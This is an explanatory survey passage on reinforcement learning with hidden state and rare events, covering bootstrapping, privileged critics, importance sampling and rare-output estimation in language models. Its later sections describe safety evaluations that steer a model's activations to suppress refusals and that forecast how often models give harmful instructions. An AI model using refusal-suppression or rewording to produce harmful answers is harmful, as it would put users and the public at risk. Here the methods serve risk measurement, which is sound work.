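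The main illustration is a T-maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square, walks down a corridor whose squares all look the same, and goes up or down at a junction. The colour of the first square shows which arm has the reward. In the averaged process, going up succeeds half the time whatever the first colour was. Suppose blue means up, the correct arm gives a reward of 1, the wrong arm gives 0, and the agent ignores the colour and goes up two times in three. Without discounting, Monte Carlo correctly values the blue start at 2/3 and the red start at 1/3. One-step learning values both at 1/2 because both lead to the same-looking corridor.

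An agent can compute both kinds of estimate from its own experience, so it can use their disagreement as a sign that it is missing something. The $\lambda$-discrepancy is the typical size of this disagreement for two settings of $\lambda$, over the observations and actions that the agent encounters:

$$\Lambda=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a)-Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\big)^2\Big]}$$

The discrepancy is zero if each observation can come from only one hidden state. For any other environment, by the main theorem, the discrepancy is either zero under every policy or nonzero under all policies except a set of measure zero. A randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being in that set, so if any policy can expose the hidden state through a nonzero discrepancy, almost every policy will.

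The theorem does not guarantee that such a policy exists. In a counterexample called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn, and the best choice at a junction depends on whether they match. The average return given either colour alone is zero, so the two estimates agree under every policy even though the agent needs both colours to choose well. Adding almost any random one-bit memory makes the estimates differ. Allen and colleagues think such cases are rare.

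They then used the discrepancy to train memory. They gave a recurrent PPO agent two value estimates with different $\lambda$ and penalized the squared difference between them. They tested it on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover with unreliable sensors looks for valuable rocks. In all four tasks, with 30 runs each, the agent with the penalty learned faster and ended with higher returns than the same recurrent agent without it. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The gains seem to come from the penalty, since agents with two value estimates but no penalty never came out best in the search over settings. The theorems apply only to estimates that have converged, so the gains during training are an experimental finding.

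The discrepancy is less useful when outcomes are rare. In the running example, the one-step and Monte Carlo values differ by 0.0005 for each action. With equal numbers of episodes for A and B, the measured difference for B is exactly half the gap between the average returns of B and A, so detecting it takes as many episodes as ranking the actions by Monte Carlo.

### Which omissions do harm

It would be too strong to say that partial observability blocks bootstrapping. When the learner has the right average value for O, its error for an action $a$ that leads there is

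$$\sum_s \big[P(s|O)-P(s|O,a)\big]\,V(s)$$

The bracket measures how informative the forgotten action is about the hidden state, and $V(s)$ accounts for how much the hidden state affects the reward. For A the error is (0.15 − 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.0005, and for B it is −0.0005.

There is no error if the hidden states all have the same value. A robot, for example, loses nothing by not seeing the colour of a wall that doesn't affect its task. There is also no error if the forgotten past gives no information about which hidden state the agent is in. Suppose M comes in two look-alike forms, one that pays 2% of the time and one that never pays, and that both actions lead to the two forms equally often. A single value of 0.01 for M is then correct after either action. Allen and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent always enters the look-alike states in the same proportions, the environment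 is equivalent to a fully observed one with some extra randomness.

Omissions range from harmless to fatal. Suppose a light comes on in M half the time and never anywhere else. Under an even policy, bootstrapping now values A at 0.00127 and B at 0.00173. The gap is less than half its true size, but the ranking is right, and finding it at two standard errors takes about 6,300 episodes in total instead of 24,000. Allen and colleagues also found that the discrepancy in the T-maze grew steadily from zero as they made the observations more ambiguous.

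Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, give an upper bound on the critic's error that includes a separate term for aliasing:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km}-b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}}\Big]\Big\|$$

Here $b_t$ is the probability of each hidden state given the whole history, $\hat b_t$ is the same probability given only what the agent remembers, and $m$ is the number of steps before bootstrapping. The inner norm is the largest difference between the probabilities that $b_t$ and $\hat b_t$ assign to any event, and the outer norm averages this difference over situations. The term is zero if the agent's memory contains all the information in the history about the hidden state. Since this is a worst-case bound, it doesn't account for cases where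 the states the agent confuses have similar values.

The loss in performance can be out of proportion to these errors in value estimates. Gözel (2026) shows this in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, using a control task simple enough to solve exactly. An agent must hold a quantity near zero while a hidden, slowly changing force pushes it around, and it is penalized for both deviations and effort. Not observing the force does little harm in itself, since the best policy without memory has a total penalty only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. But a one-step actor-critic method has its only equilibrium at a policy whose penalty is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. When Gözel started six runs at the best memoryless policy, all six moved away from it.

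The critic's formula has the right form for the true value function, so its errors come entirely from its inputs. In the long run, the hidden force adds exactly as much motion as the agent's corrections remove. In the observed quantity alone, deviations seem to persist almost regardless of what the agent does, so the critic greatly overestimates how bad large deviations are. At the best memoryless policy, its value estimate curves 15 times as sharply as it should. The actor therefore makes stronger and stronger corrections, and the balance point is at 15 times the best strength.

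### Longer returns and their variance

One remedy is to bootstrap later by raising $\lambda$. In Gözel's task, going from 0 to 0.95 barely lowers the excess cost of the policy at which learning is in balance, but at 0.99 the excess is only 1.5%. The required $\lambda$ depends on how long the hidden force persists. The excess halves when the learner looks ahead roughly two to three and a half times the force's correlation time, a measure of that persistence. At $\lambda=0.97$, the calculated excess is about 30% in the standard task but only 4% if the force fades twice as fast, so a $\lambda$ that works in one environment can fail in another.

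Neural networks trained with PPO for 10 million steps behaved much as the calculation predicted. The lowest cost a memoryless policy can achieve is 0.220. With $\lambda=0.99$ the median agent's cost was 0.234, and with $\lambda=0.9$ it was 0.318. The evidence covers one task and one implementation, and Gözel does not prove that learning always converges to the balance point.

Longer returns bring back the variance that bootstrapping was meant to remove. The running example shows this exactly. TD($\lambda$) gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the value of O and weight $\lambda$ to the actual return. The value of O is the same for both actions, so it cancels from the comparison:

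$$\hat Q^{\lambda}(B)-\hat Q^{\lambda}(A)=\lambda\,\big(\bar G_B-\bar G_A\big)$$

where $\bar G_A$ and $\bar G_B$ are the average returns after each action. Any $\lambda$ above zero therefore ranks the actions just as Monte Carlo does and needs the same 24,000 episodes. If the agent also collects the irrelevant rewards from the first variant, it needs 16 million. In longer tasks an intermediate $\lambda$ can do better, because once the agent reaches observations that are not ambiguous, bootstrapping from them removes the noise that comes afterwards.

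### Memory and the loss of pooling

An agent can also keep a record of the past to make its observations less ambiguous. If it uses its whole history as the state, the Markov property holds automatically because no earlier information is left out. But histories rarely repeat. With ten possible observations per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five, and each would need its own value estimate. Different paths never lead to the same state, so the agent can no longer pool experience across them.

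If the agent in the running example remembers its action, it has separate values for "O after A" and "O after B". These values are correct on average but share no data, so the method reduces to Monte Carlo, as it did for the shop with a separate checkout state for each page version, and the agent needs 24,000 episodes again. Without memory, it pools all the data and learns nothing about the choice. A better summary of the past would not help in this case, because each episode gives the agent only an action and a reward. The savings came from the agent's observations of M, which no algorithm can recover from actions and rewards alone.

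Most tasks are less extreme, and a good memory would keep only what helps predict the future. Recent work offers partial answers about what to keep. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) notes that learning from a window of recent observations quickly becomes intractable as the window grows. It replaces the window with exponential moving averages of past observations, in which older observations gradually fade. It proves that in certain environments this takes far fewer samples than a window, provided that similar averages have similar values. Under this assumption, histories no longer have to be identical to share data, which restores some pooling.

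An agent may not learn to use relevant information it is given. Gözel gave some PPO agents the last 32 observations, enough to estimate the hidden force. They did no better than agents with only the current observation, and changing $\lambda$ affected both in the same way. This is not strong evidence against memory in general, because an earlier implementation had benefited from the extra observations over a shorter training run, and Gözel did not test recurrent networks. Allen and colleagues' recurrent agents gained from memory, but gained more when the training objective explicitly rewarded them for resolving hidden state.

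*Remember what you did?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement. A compressed record of past actions helped most in tasks where the most was hidden, and it generally did no harm where the current camera frame was sufficient. More demonstrations could not make up for a missing memory. In one variant, the memory was trained first, and then action training was immediately allowed to modify it. Those robots succeeded only 46% of the time, the worst result of any variant, because the later training erased the memory before they could benefit from it.

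### Critics that receive hidden information

The critic is used only during training, so it can receive information that the policy will never have. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic method and call the extra information privileged. In the running example, if the critic's input includes whether the agent is in M, it can learn that M is valuable and that B leads there more often. The agent then needs only about 2,000 episodes, as if it could observe M itself. The finished policy doesn't need to observe M because the only choice comes at the start.

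With such a critic, the aliasing term in Lambrechts and colleagues' bound disappears. The critic must receive the agent's memory as well as the true state, because that memory affects the agent's later actions and so its future rewards. Earlier versions that used the true state alone gave biased gradients. Lambrechts and colleagues also point out that the method has to fit the policy's update to advantages that vary with information the policy lacks, which can leave a larger residual error than fitting ordinary advantages. Their analysis assumes linear value estimates and a fixed rule for updating the memory, so it explains why privileged critics can help but doesn't predict by how much. In Gözel's task, a critic with the full state removes the bias entirely.

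A critic does not always need full access to the state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that a critic can use any signal that depends on the hidden state and still give unbiased policy gradients. In their experiments, critics with carefully chosen signals matched or outperformed critics with the full state. Some developers instead train an expert policy on the privileged information, then train the real policy to imitate it. But the expert may act on information that the imitator cannot access. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) cites some evidence that privileged critics can reduce the data or computation needed for learning, but describes the theory of these methods as otherwise largely unexplored.

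In robotics, the hidden information usually comes from a simulator. For a 270-gram walking robot, *Around the World* (2026) gave the critic 22 extra measurements that the policy running on the robot does not receive, including the robot's true velocity and the forces disturbing it. Where nobody can supply the hidden state, posterior value functions infer it from what happens after the action.

For language models, privileged information can be a reference answer, a grading rubric or the hidden state of a software environment. *Le Critique* (2026) also includes the model's other attempts at the same task and their rewards, and reports that critics with privileged information consistently improved the trained models. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) also builds the critic's extra input from information already available during training, so it needs no outside expert.

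Mathematics problems are a special case, because the prompt already determines the correct answer. A critic given the reference answer does not have to solve the problem, but the answer does not distinguish states that look the same, so there is less reason to expect the gains seen under true partial observability. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), giving the critic the reference answer made training rewards rise faster, but the model's score on separate competition problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to a small training set.

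*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that a privileged critic predicted returns much better than an ordinary critic but barely improved the trained model. At the last token of an answer, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in returns, compared with 53% for the ordinary critic. The accuracy of the resulting models differed by at most 0.9 percentage points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096. This is probably because the two critics were nearly identical near the start of an answer and diverged only later, after the model had made most of the choices that determine whether it succeeds.

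## Making rare events common in simulation (from 2008)

Besides giving a critic access to hidden state, a simulator can make rare events happen more often. This shortens the wait for the first reward, which bootstrapping cannot do. But the agent then learns from data in which rare events are too common, so its estimates need correcting. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each episode by how likely it is in the real environment compared with the simulator.

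Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an episode $x$ in the real environment, $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator, and $h(x)$ the quantity to average, such as the return. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)]=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. The correction is exact on average if the simulator can produce every episode that contributes to the real average. Statisticians call switching distributions in this way a change of measure, and hindsight credit assignment later applied the same technique to the agent's past actions.

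In the running example, action A earns a reward with probability 0.001. Suppose the simulator makes A lead to M with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, and makes M always lead to the reward instead of doing so with probability 0.01. Half of all episodes then succeed, and each success is given a weight of (0.1/0.5) × (0.01/1) = 0.002 instead of 1, so the average is still 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. The number of episodes needed depends on the simulated success rate of 0.5 instead of the real one, so 10% precision takes about 100 episodes instead of 100,000.

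Anyone who knows all these probabilities could multiply them. Importance sampling is useful when engineers know how often a cable breaks, for example, but not how that affects the agent's return. If they know only that M gives a reward 1% of the time, they can make it give one every time and count each reward as 0.01. Ranking A and B then takes about 100 episodes per action instead of 12,000. The saving also applies in the variant with hidden state, where bootstrapping failed, because the agent averages whole episodes and doesn't have to see M.

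Importance sampling does not help with the irrelevant rewards in the other variant, because they occur in every episode, however often M pays. If M pays half the time in the simulator and the irrelevant rewards average zero, the number of episodes per action rises from 8 million to about 9 million, because the weights add some variance.

The agent could rank A and B without weights here, but in general that is unsafe. Suppose A also brought a guaranteed reward of 0.01. A would then be the better action, worth 0.011 against 0.002 for B. In a simulator where M always gives its reward, the uncorrected averages would be 0.11 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent would choose B.

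### The zero-variance distribution

Some sampling distributions are better than others, and one is perfect. If $h$ is never negative, the best choice is

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,h(x)}{\mathbb{E}_p[h]}$$

Every weighted sample $p(x)h(x)/q^*(x)$ then equals $\mathbb{E}_p[h]$, so a single episode gives the exact answer. When $h$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $q^*$ is the real distribution restricted to successful episodes. In the example, A would always lead to M, M would always give a reward, and each reward would count as 0.001.

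The trouble is the denominator, which is the very number the agent wants to estimate. Building the distribution one step at a time runs into the same problem. The perfect simulator multiplies the real probability of each next state $s'$ by

$$\frac{r+\gamma V(s')}{V(s)}$$

so it sends the agent towards valuable states more often, but this requires the correct values. A practical method can start from rough values, use them to adjust the simulator, and use the simulated data to improve the values.

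### Turning up the rate of rare events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built this loop into temporal-difference learning. They assumed that engineers could change only one thing in the simulator, the rate of rare events. In each state $s$, a rare event determines the next state with a small probability $\varepsilon(s)$, and the normal dynamics determine it otherwise:

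$$p(s'|s,a)=(1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s'|s,a)+\varepsilon(s)\,g(s'|s)$$

The normal part $f$ depends on the agent's action, but the rare part $g$ does not. For example, a gust of wind can flip a robot regardless of what it is doing. Rare events also lead to states that normal transitions never reach, so the learner can always tell which kind has occurred.

The simulator replaces $\varepsilon$ with a higher rate $\hat\varepsilon$ and leaves $f$ and $g$ alone. Both cancel from the weights, so nobody has to know them:

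$$w=\begin{cases}\varepsilon(s)/\hat\varepsilon(s) & \text{after a rare event}\\[2pt] (1-\varepsilon(s))/(1-\hat\varepsilon(s)) & \text{after a normal transition}\end{cases}$$

With a real rate of 0.001 and a simulated rate of 0.5, a rare event gets a weight of 0.002 and a normal transition gets 1.998. In its one-step form, the learning rule is the usual one with a weighted target:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\big[w\,(r+\gamma V(s'))-V(s)\big]$$

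The method also learns what rate to simulate. It keeps two running averages for each state. $T(s)$ averages $\varepsilon(s)(r+\gamma V(s'))$ over rare events, and $U(s)$ averages $(1-\varepsilon(s))(r+\gamma V(s'))$ over normal transitions. These are the contributions of the two kinds of transition to the value of $s$, and the simulated rate follows their proportions:

$$\hat\varepsilon(s)=\frac{|T(s)|}{|T(s)|+|U(s)|}$$

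If rare events account for 30% of a state's value, the simulator ends up producing them 30% of the time. The rate starts at 50%, and fixed limits keep it away from 0% and 100%. Adjusting one rate per state usually cannot produce the zero-variance distribution, but it moves the simulator closer to it. Frank and colleagues proved that the estimated values converge to the correct ones.

The first experiments used random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 for a reward of about 10,000. Ordinary temporal-difference learning got 2,300 steps for every step of the new method, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, but it still did worse over 70 runs. The new method nearly matched an older one that could alter every transition probability in the simulator.

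The second test used a telecommunications network connecting ten North American cities. Each link fails about once in 1,460 days and stays down for about 12 hours. The policy builds a network without spare routes, so any failure cuts cities off from each other and brings heavy penalties. One episode covers ten simulated years. The adaptive rule raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days per link, 27 times the real rate. Its value estimate settled quickly, while ordinary temporal-difference estimates fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

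In both tests, Frank and colleagues only evaluated a fixed policy. Their assumption about actions also excludes many tasks. It holds for M's payout in the running example, which is the same whichever action led there, but fails for a robot that occasionally falls because of the way it walks, since the falls have no separate rate to increase.

The method also requires knowing the real rate. If engineers think M gives a reward 2% of the time when it really does so 1% of the time, the estimated values of A and B both double, and running more episodes doesn't correct the error. The ranking stays the same in this case, but it might change if the actions also brought other rewards. Frank and colleagues thought the real rates could be learned from data but expected this to be difficult in practice.

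### Learning the policy and the simulator together

In 2016, Ciosek and Whiteson, in *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, dropped the requirement to say in advance which events matter. Their simulator has adjustable settings $\psi$, such as wind speed or friction, that the agent cannot control in reality. The method alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy with a policy gradient, weighting each episode by

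$$w=\frac{p(s_1)}{q_\psi(s_1)}\prod_{t}\frac{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{q_\psi(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}$$

The probabilities of the agent's actions cancel because the same policy acts in both environments. The second update changes $\psi$ to reduce the variance of that gradient estimate. A rare crash with a huge penalty contributes a lot to this variance, so the simulator learns to produce such crashes more often.

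They call this off-environment learning, by analogy with off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from data generated by another. Their method outperformed an ordinary policy gradient on a simulated robot arm and on three versions of mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Each comparison averaged 48 runs. The short workshop paper gives only learning curves, so the gains are hard to quantify.

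Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treated the environment as an adversary that learns to make a fixed agent fail. At every step, the adversary uses the current value estimates to adjust its behaviour towards the zero-variance distribution. In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, the estimate settled after 552 episodes, 35 times fewer than the 19,306 needed with plain averaging. Because the episodes were longer, the method reduced the number of simulated steps only about ninefold, from 78,300 to 8,884.

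### Weights multiply over long episodes

The product in the off-environment weight is a problem when episodes are long. The average weight is always 1, so its second moment, the average of $w^2$, shows how unevenly the weights are spread. If the weights at different steps are independent, their second moments multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w_1^2w_2^2\cdots w_n^2\big]=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_q[w_t^2]$$

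Raising the rate of an event from 0.1% to about 9% per step gives the weights a second moment of 1.1 after one step and $1.1^{50}\approx 117$ after 50. Dividing the number of episodes by this figure gives roughly the number of ordinary episodes they are worth, so 1,000 weighted episodes are worth about nine. After 100 steps the second moment is almost 14,000, and a few episodes with enormous weights determine the whole estimate.

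This growth isn't inevitable, since under the zero-variance distribution the weighted return is the same in every episode, however long. Most of the growth comes from altering steps that have little to do with the outcome, so it helps to alter only a few. Bootstrapping also helps, because a one-step update contains only one weight. But where hidden state forces the agent to use whole-episode returns, each return must be multiplied by the full product of weights.

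### Finding the failures of a trained agent

To estimate how often a trained agent fails catastrophically, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) altered only the starting conditions, so each episode has a single weight regardless of its length. Its two tasks were keeping a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose and driving a simulated car on a randomly generated track without hitting a wall.

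After 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so testing would take more episodes than training. Developers usually test for far less time than they train, so they would probably conclude that the agent never falls.

With so few falls, there is almost no data on which poses are dangerous. The researchers therefore used existing records from the training run, which included earlier, weaker versions of the same agent that fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. The network is in effect a value function for an opponent who gets a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails.

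This also pools data, but across agents instead of paths. Suppose an early agent falls 1,000 times as often as the final one, but from the same kinds of pose. The network then learns which poses are dangerous 1,000 times faster than it would from the final agent. Its estimate of how often the final agent falls may be wrong, but the choice of tests depends only on the relative danger of the poses.

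To find a failure, the method draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling. With $f(x)$ as the probability of failure from start $x$, the best sampling distribution is

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root appears because a dangerous start leads to failure only some of the time, and the simulator cannot control the remaining randomness. The variance depends on $\sum_x p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest for this choice of $q$. If one pose is four times as dangerous as another, the method oversamples it only twice as much. When the start determines the outcome, $f(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the formula again gives the zero-variance distribution.

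| Task | Random testing (episodes) | With the failure predictor (episodes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed for an estimate to be within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time. The reductions are much smaller in these rows because a search needs to find only one failure of any kind, while an estimate must account for every kind in the right proportion. The 3,100-fold gain therefore applies to finding failures, not to measuring risk.

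Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Including that, the search was 61 times faster.

The researchers also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved during training. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of the agents because none of them failed. The agent chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. These methods do not directly train a better policy, but developers can add the dangerous starting conditions to the training data.

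### Failures that the sampler misses

An agent that fails in a new way is a more serious problem, because its weaker predecessors' records would contain no sign of that failure. Suppose an agent has two kinds of failure, each with a real probability of 0.0005. The simulator produces the first kind in half of all episodes but the second kind only once in a million. After 100 episodes, the estimated failure rate will almost always be close to 0.0005, with an apparent standard error of 10%, even though the true rate is 0.001.

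The estimate is still correct on average. In about one in 10,000 such tests, the second kind of failure appears with a weight of 500 and pushes the estimate to about 5, although a probability cannot exceed 1. In all the other tests, nothing in the data shows that half the risk is missing. With plain averaging, 100 episodes would probably have shown no failures, and anyone applying the rule of three would at least know that the rate could be as high as 3%.

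Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause underestimates and describe several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous start. For the humanoid, they used a type of network that predicts higher risk for unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if they find several failures. This last safeguard is weak where it matters most, because random tests can't check the guided estimate when failures are too rare for them to find.

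### Rare outputs of language models

Language models avoid one of the difficulties, guessing a real event rate, because anyone with access to the model can calculate the exact probability of an output by multiplying its token probabilities. The probability of the inputs still has to be estimated, because it depends on what users will type.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided that question by defining the input distributions themselves, such as random strings of Spanish tokens or pieces of Python code. They tested methods for estimating how often a small model with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token first as its next output. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and determined the true values from 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run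 the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two forms of importance sampling. One makes individual input tokens more likely if they raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score. The paper compares these with methods that never look for a triggering input. The better of those methods records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, some of which may produce the target.

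Both forms of importance sampling gave better estimates than the alternatives. The token-by-token version did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones. But importance sampling works only if it finds an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

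The same problem arises without cryptography. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest targets in this setting, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. The paper instead uses splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten samples from the stage before. Splitting on the model's activations beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

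Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full-length answers from models with up to several billion parameters. For a given harmful request, they estimate how often the model complies. A single answer is not enough to show this. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once with its most likely tokens, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it generated 10,000 random answers per request.

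To get harmful answers more often, the researchers make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model. Two adjustments keep the weights under control. The unsafe version writes only the first part of the answer before the original model takes over, so all later tokens have a weight of 1. The researchers also mix some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version, so it can still produce anything the original could.

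The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method also produces estimates far below one in 10,000, but the comparisons used only 10,000 samples, which is too few to check them.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare outputs without altering the model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how promising they look. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is correct on average with any grouping,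 but the method's efficiency depends heavily on the grouping. For toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best grouping needed half as many samples as plain sampling, while grouping by a toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many.

The same study has some of the clearest evidence that altered sampling can miss failures. The researchers first estimated the probability of stories above a high toxicity threshold. Two methods with altered sampling distributions, including the one by Angell and colleagues, came within 8% of the reference value. The researchers then lowered the threshold, which made the true probability more than six times as high, and reused the same samples. Both methods now underestimated the probability by about 60%, because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely sampled the newly included ones. The best versions of the new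 method stayed within about 2%. Reusing old samples is a demanding test, but definitions of harm change, and a developer may not know which failures the original definition left out.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a different use for such methods, studying what a model's rare outputs have in common as well as how often they occur.

### Forecasting from small test sets

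A company may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the first number towards the second without making the failure more common. For each test query $i$, they measure the probability $p_i$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if no sampled answer ever shows it. They convert this into a score

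$$\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log P(\psi_i>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they set the left side to $\log(1/n)$ and solve for $\psi$.

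The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 automatically generated queries for each. With 900 queries as input, 86% of forecasts for the riskiest query among 90,000 were correct to within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

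The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. They suggested importance sampling as a way to do this with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues later combined the two ideas. Using estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% fairly accurately.

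The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. The results on rewording suggest that even small differences could matter. In one case, a paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the agents themselves so that forecasts based on a small set of tasks hold on a larger one.

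*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's weights or probabilities. The method generates prompts from random numbers and uses splitting to move towards prompts that produce longer or more repetitive answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. These estimates can be used to compare models under the same conditions, but they don't predict how often the behaviour will occur with real users, because the prompts are artificial.

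## Hindsight credit assignment and actions not taken (2019)

Most of the episode counts so far assume that the agent tries A and B equally often. Learning agents seldom do this for long, and an episode that starts with A doesn't count toward B's average return.

Suppose the agent picks B only 1% of the time, perhaps because its first reward happened to follow A. Ranking the actions at two standard errors then takes about 800,000 episodes, compared with 24,000 under an even policy. This is fewer than the 1.2 million needed to collect 12,000 episodes with B, because the agent's estimate of A's value is almost exact, which allows a larger error in B's. A simulator in which M always yields a reward cuts the totals to about 6,400 for the uneven policy and 200 for the even one, but the uneven policy is still about 30 times slower.

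### Bandit feedback and full feedback

Theorists study this cost in the bandit problem, where a learner picks one of $K$ actions in each of $T$ rounds. With bandit feedback, it sees only the reward of the action it picked. With full feedback, it also sees what every other action would have brought in that round. The usual yardstick is regret, which is the total reward of the best single action minus the learner's own total. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, give the standard rates at which the lowest possible worst-case regret grows:

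$$\sqrt{T\log K}\ \text{ with full feedback,}\qquad \sqrt{KT}\ \text{ with bandit feedback}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the regret per round. To push it below a small $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with full feedback and $K/\varepsilon^2$ with bandit feedback. For 100 actions, bandit feedback requires about 22 times as many rounds. *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (2014) similarly converts a factor of $\sqrt K$ in regret into a factor of $K$ in rounds.

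With two actions these rates barely differ, so they don't explain the 800,000 episodes. Good bandit algorithms reach their rate by deliberately returning to actions they have rarely tried, which an agent that simply follows its policy doesn't do.

The difference is larger for the simplest rule, which is to pick the action with the best average so far. If each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, this rule has bounded regret under full feedback, according to *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018), so the learner eventually stops losing reward. Under bandit feedback, its regret grows in proportion to $T$, while better algorithms keep the growth logarithmic. In the running example, an agent that chooses between A and B by coin flip until its first reward gets that reward from A one time in three. When that happens, A's average is above zero and B's is zero, so the agent never tries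 B again and keeps losing 0.001 per episode. With full feedback, it would keep seeing B's results and soon switch.

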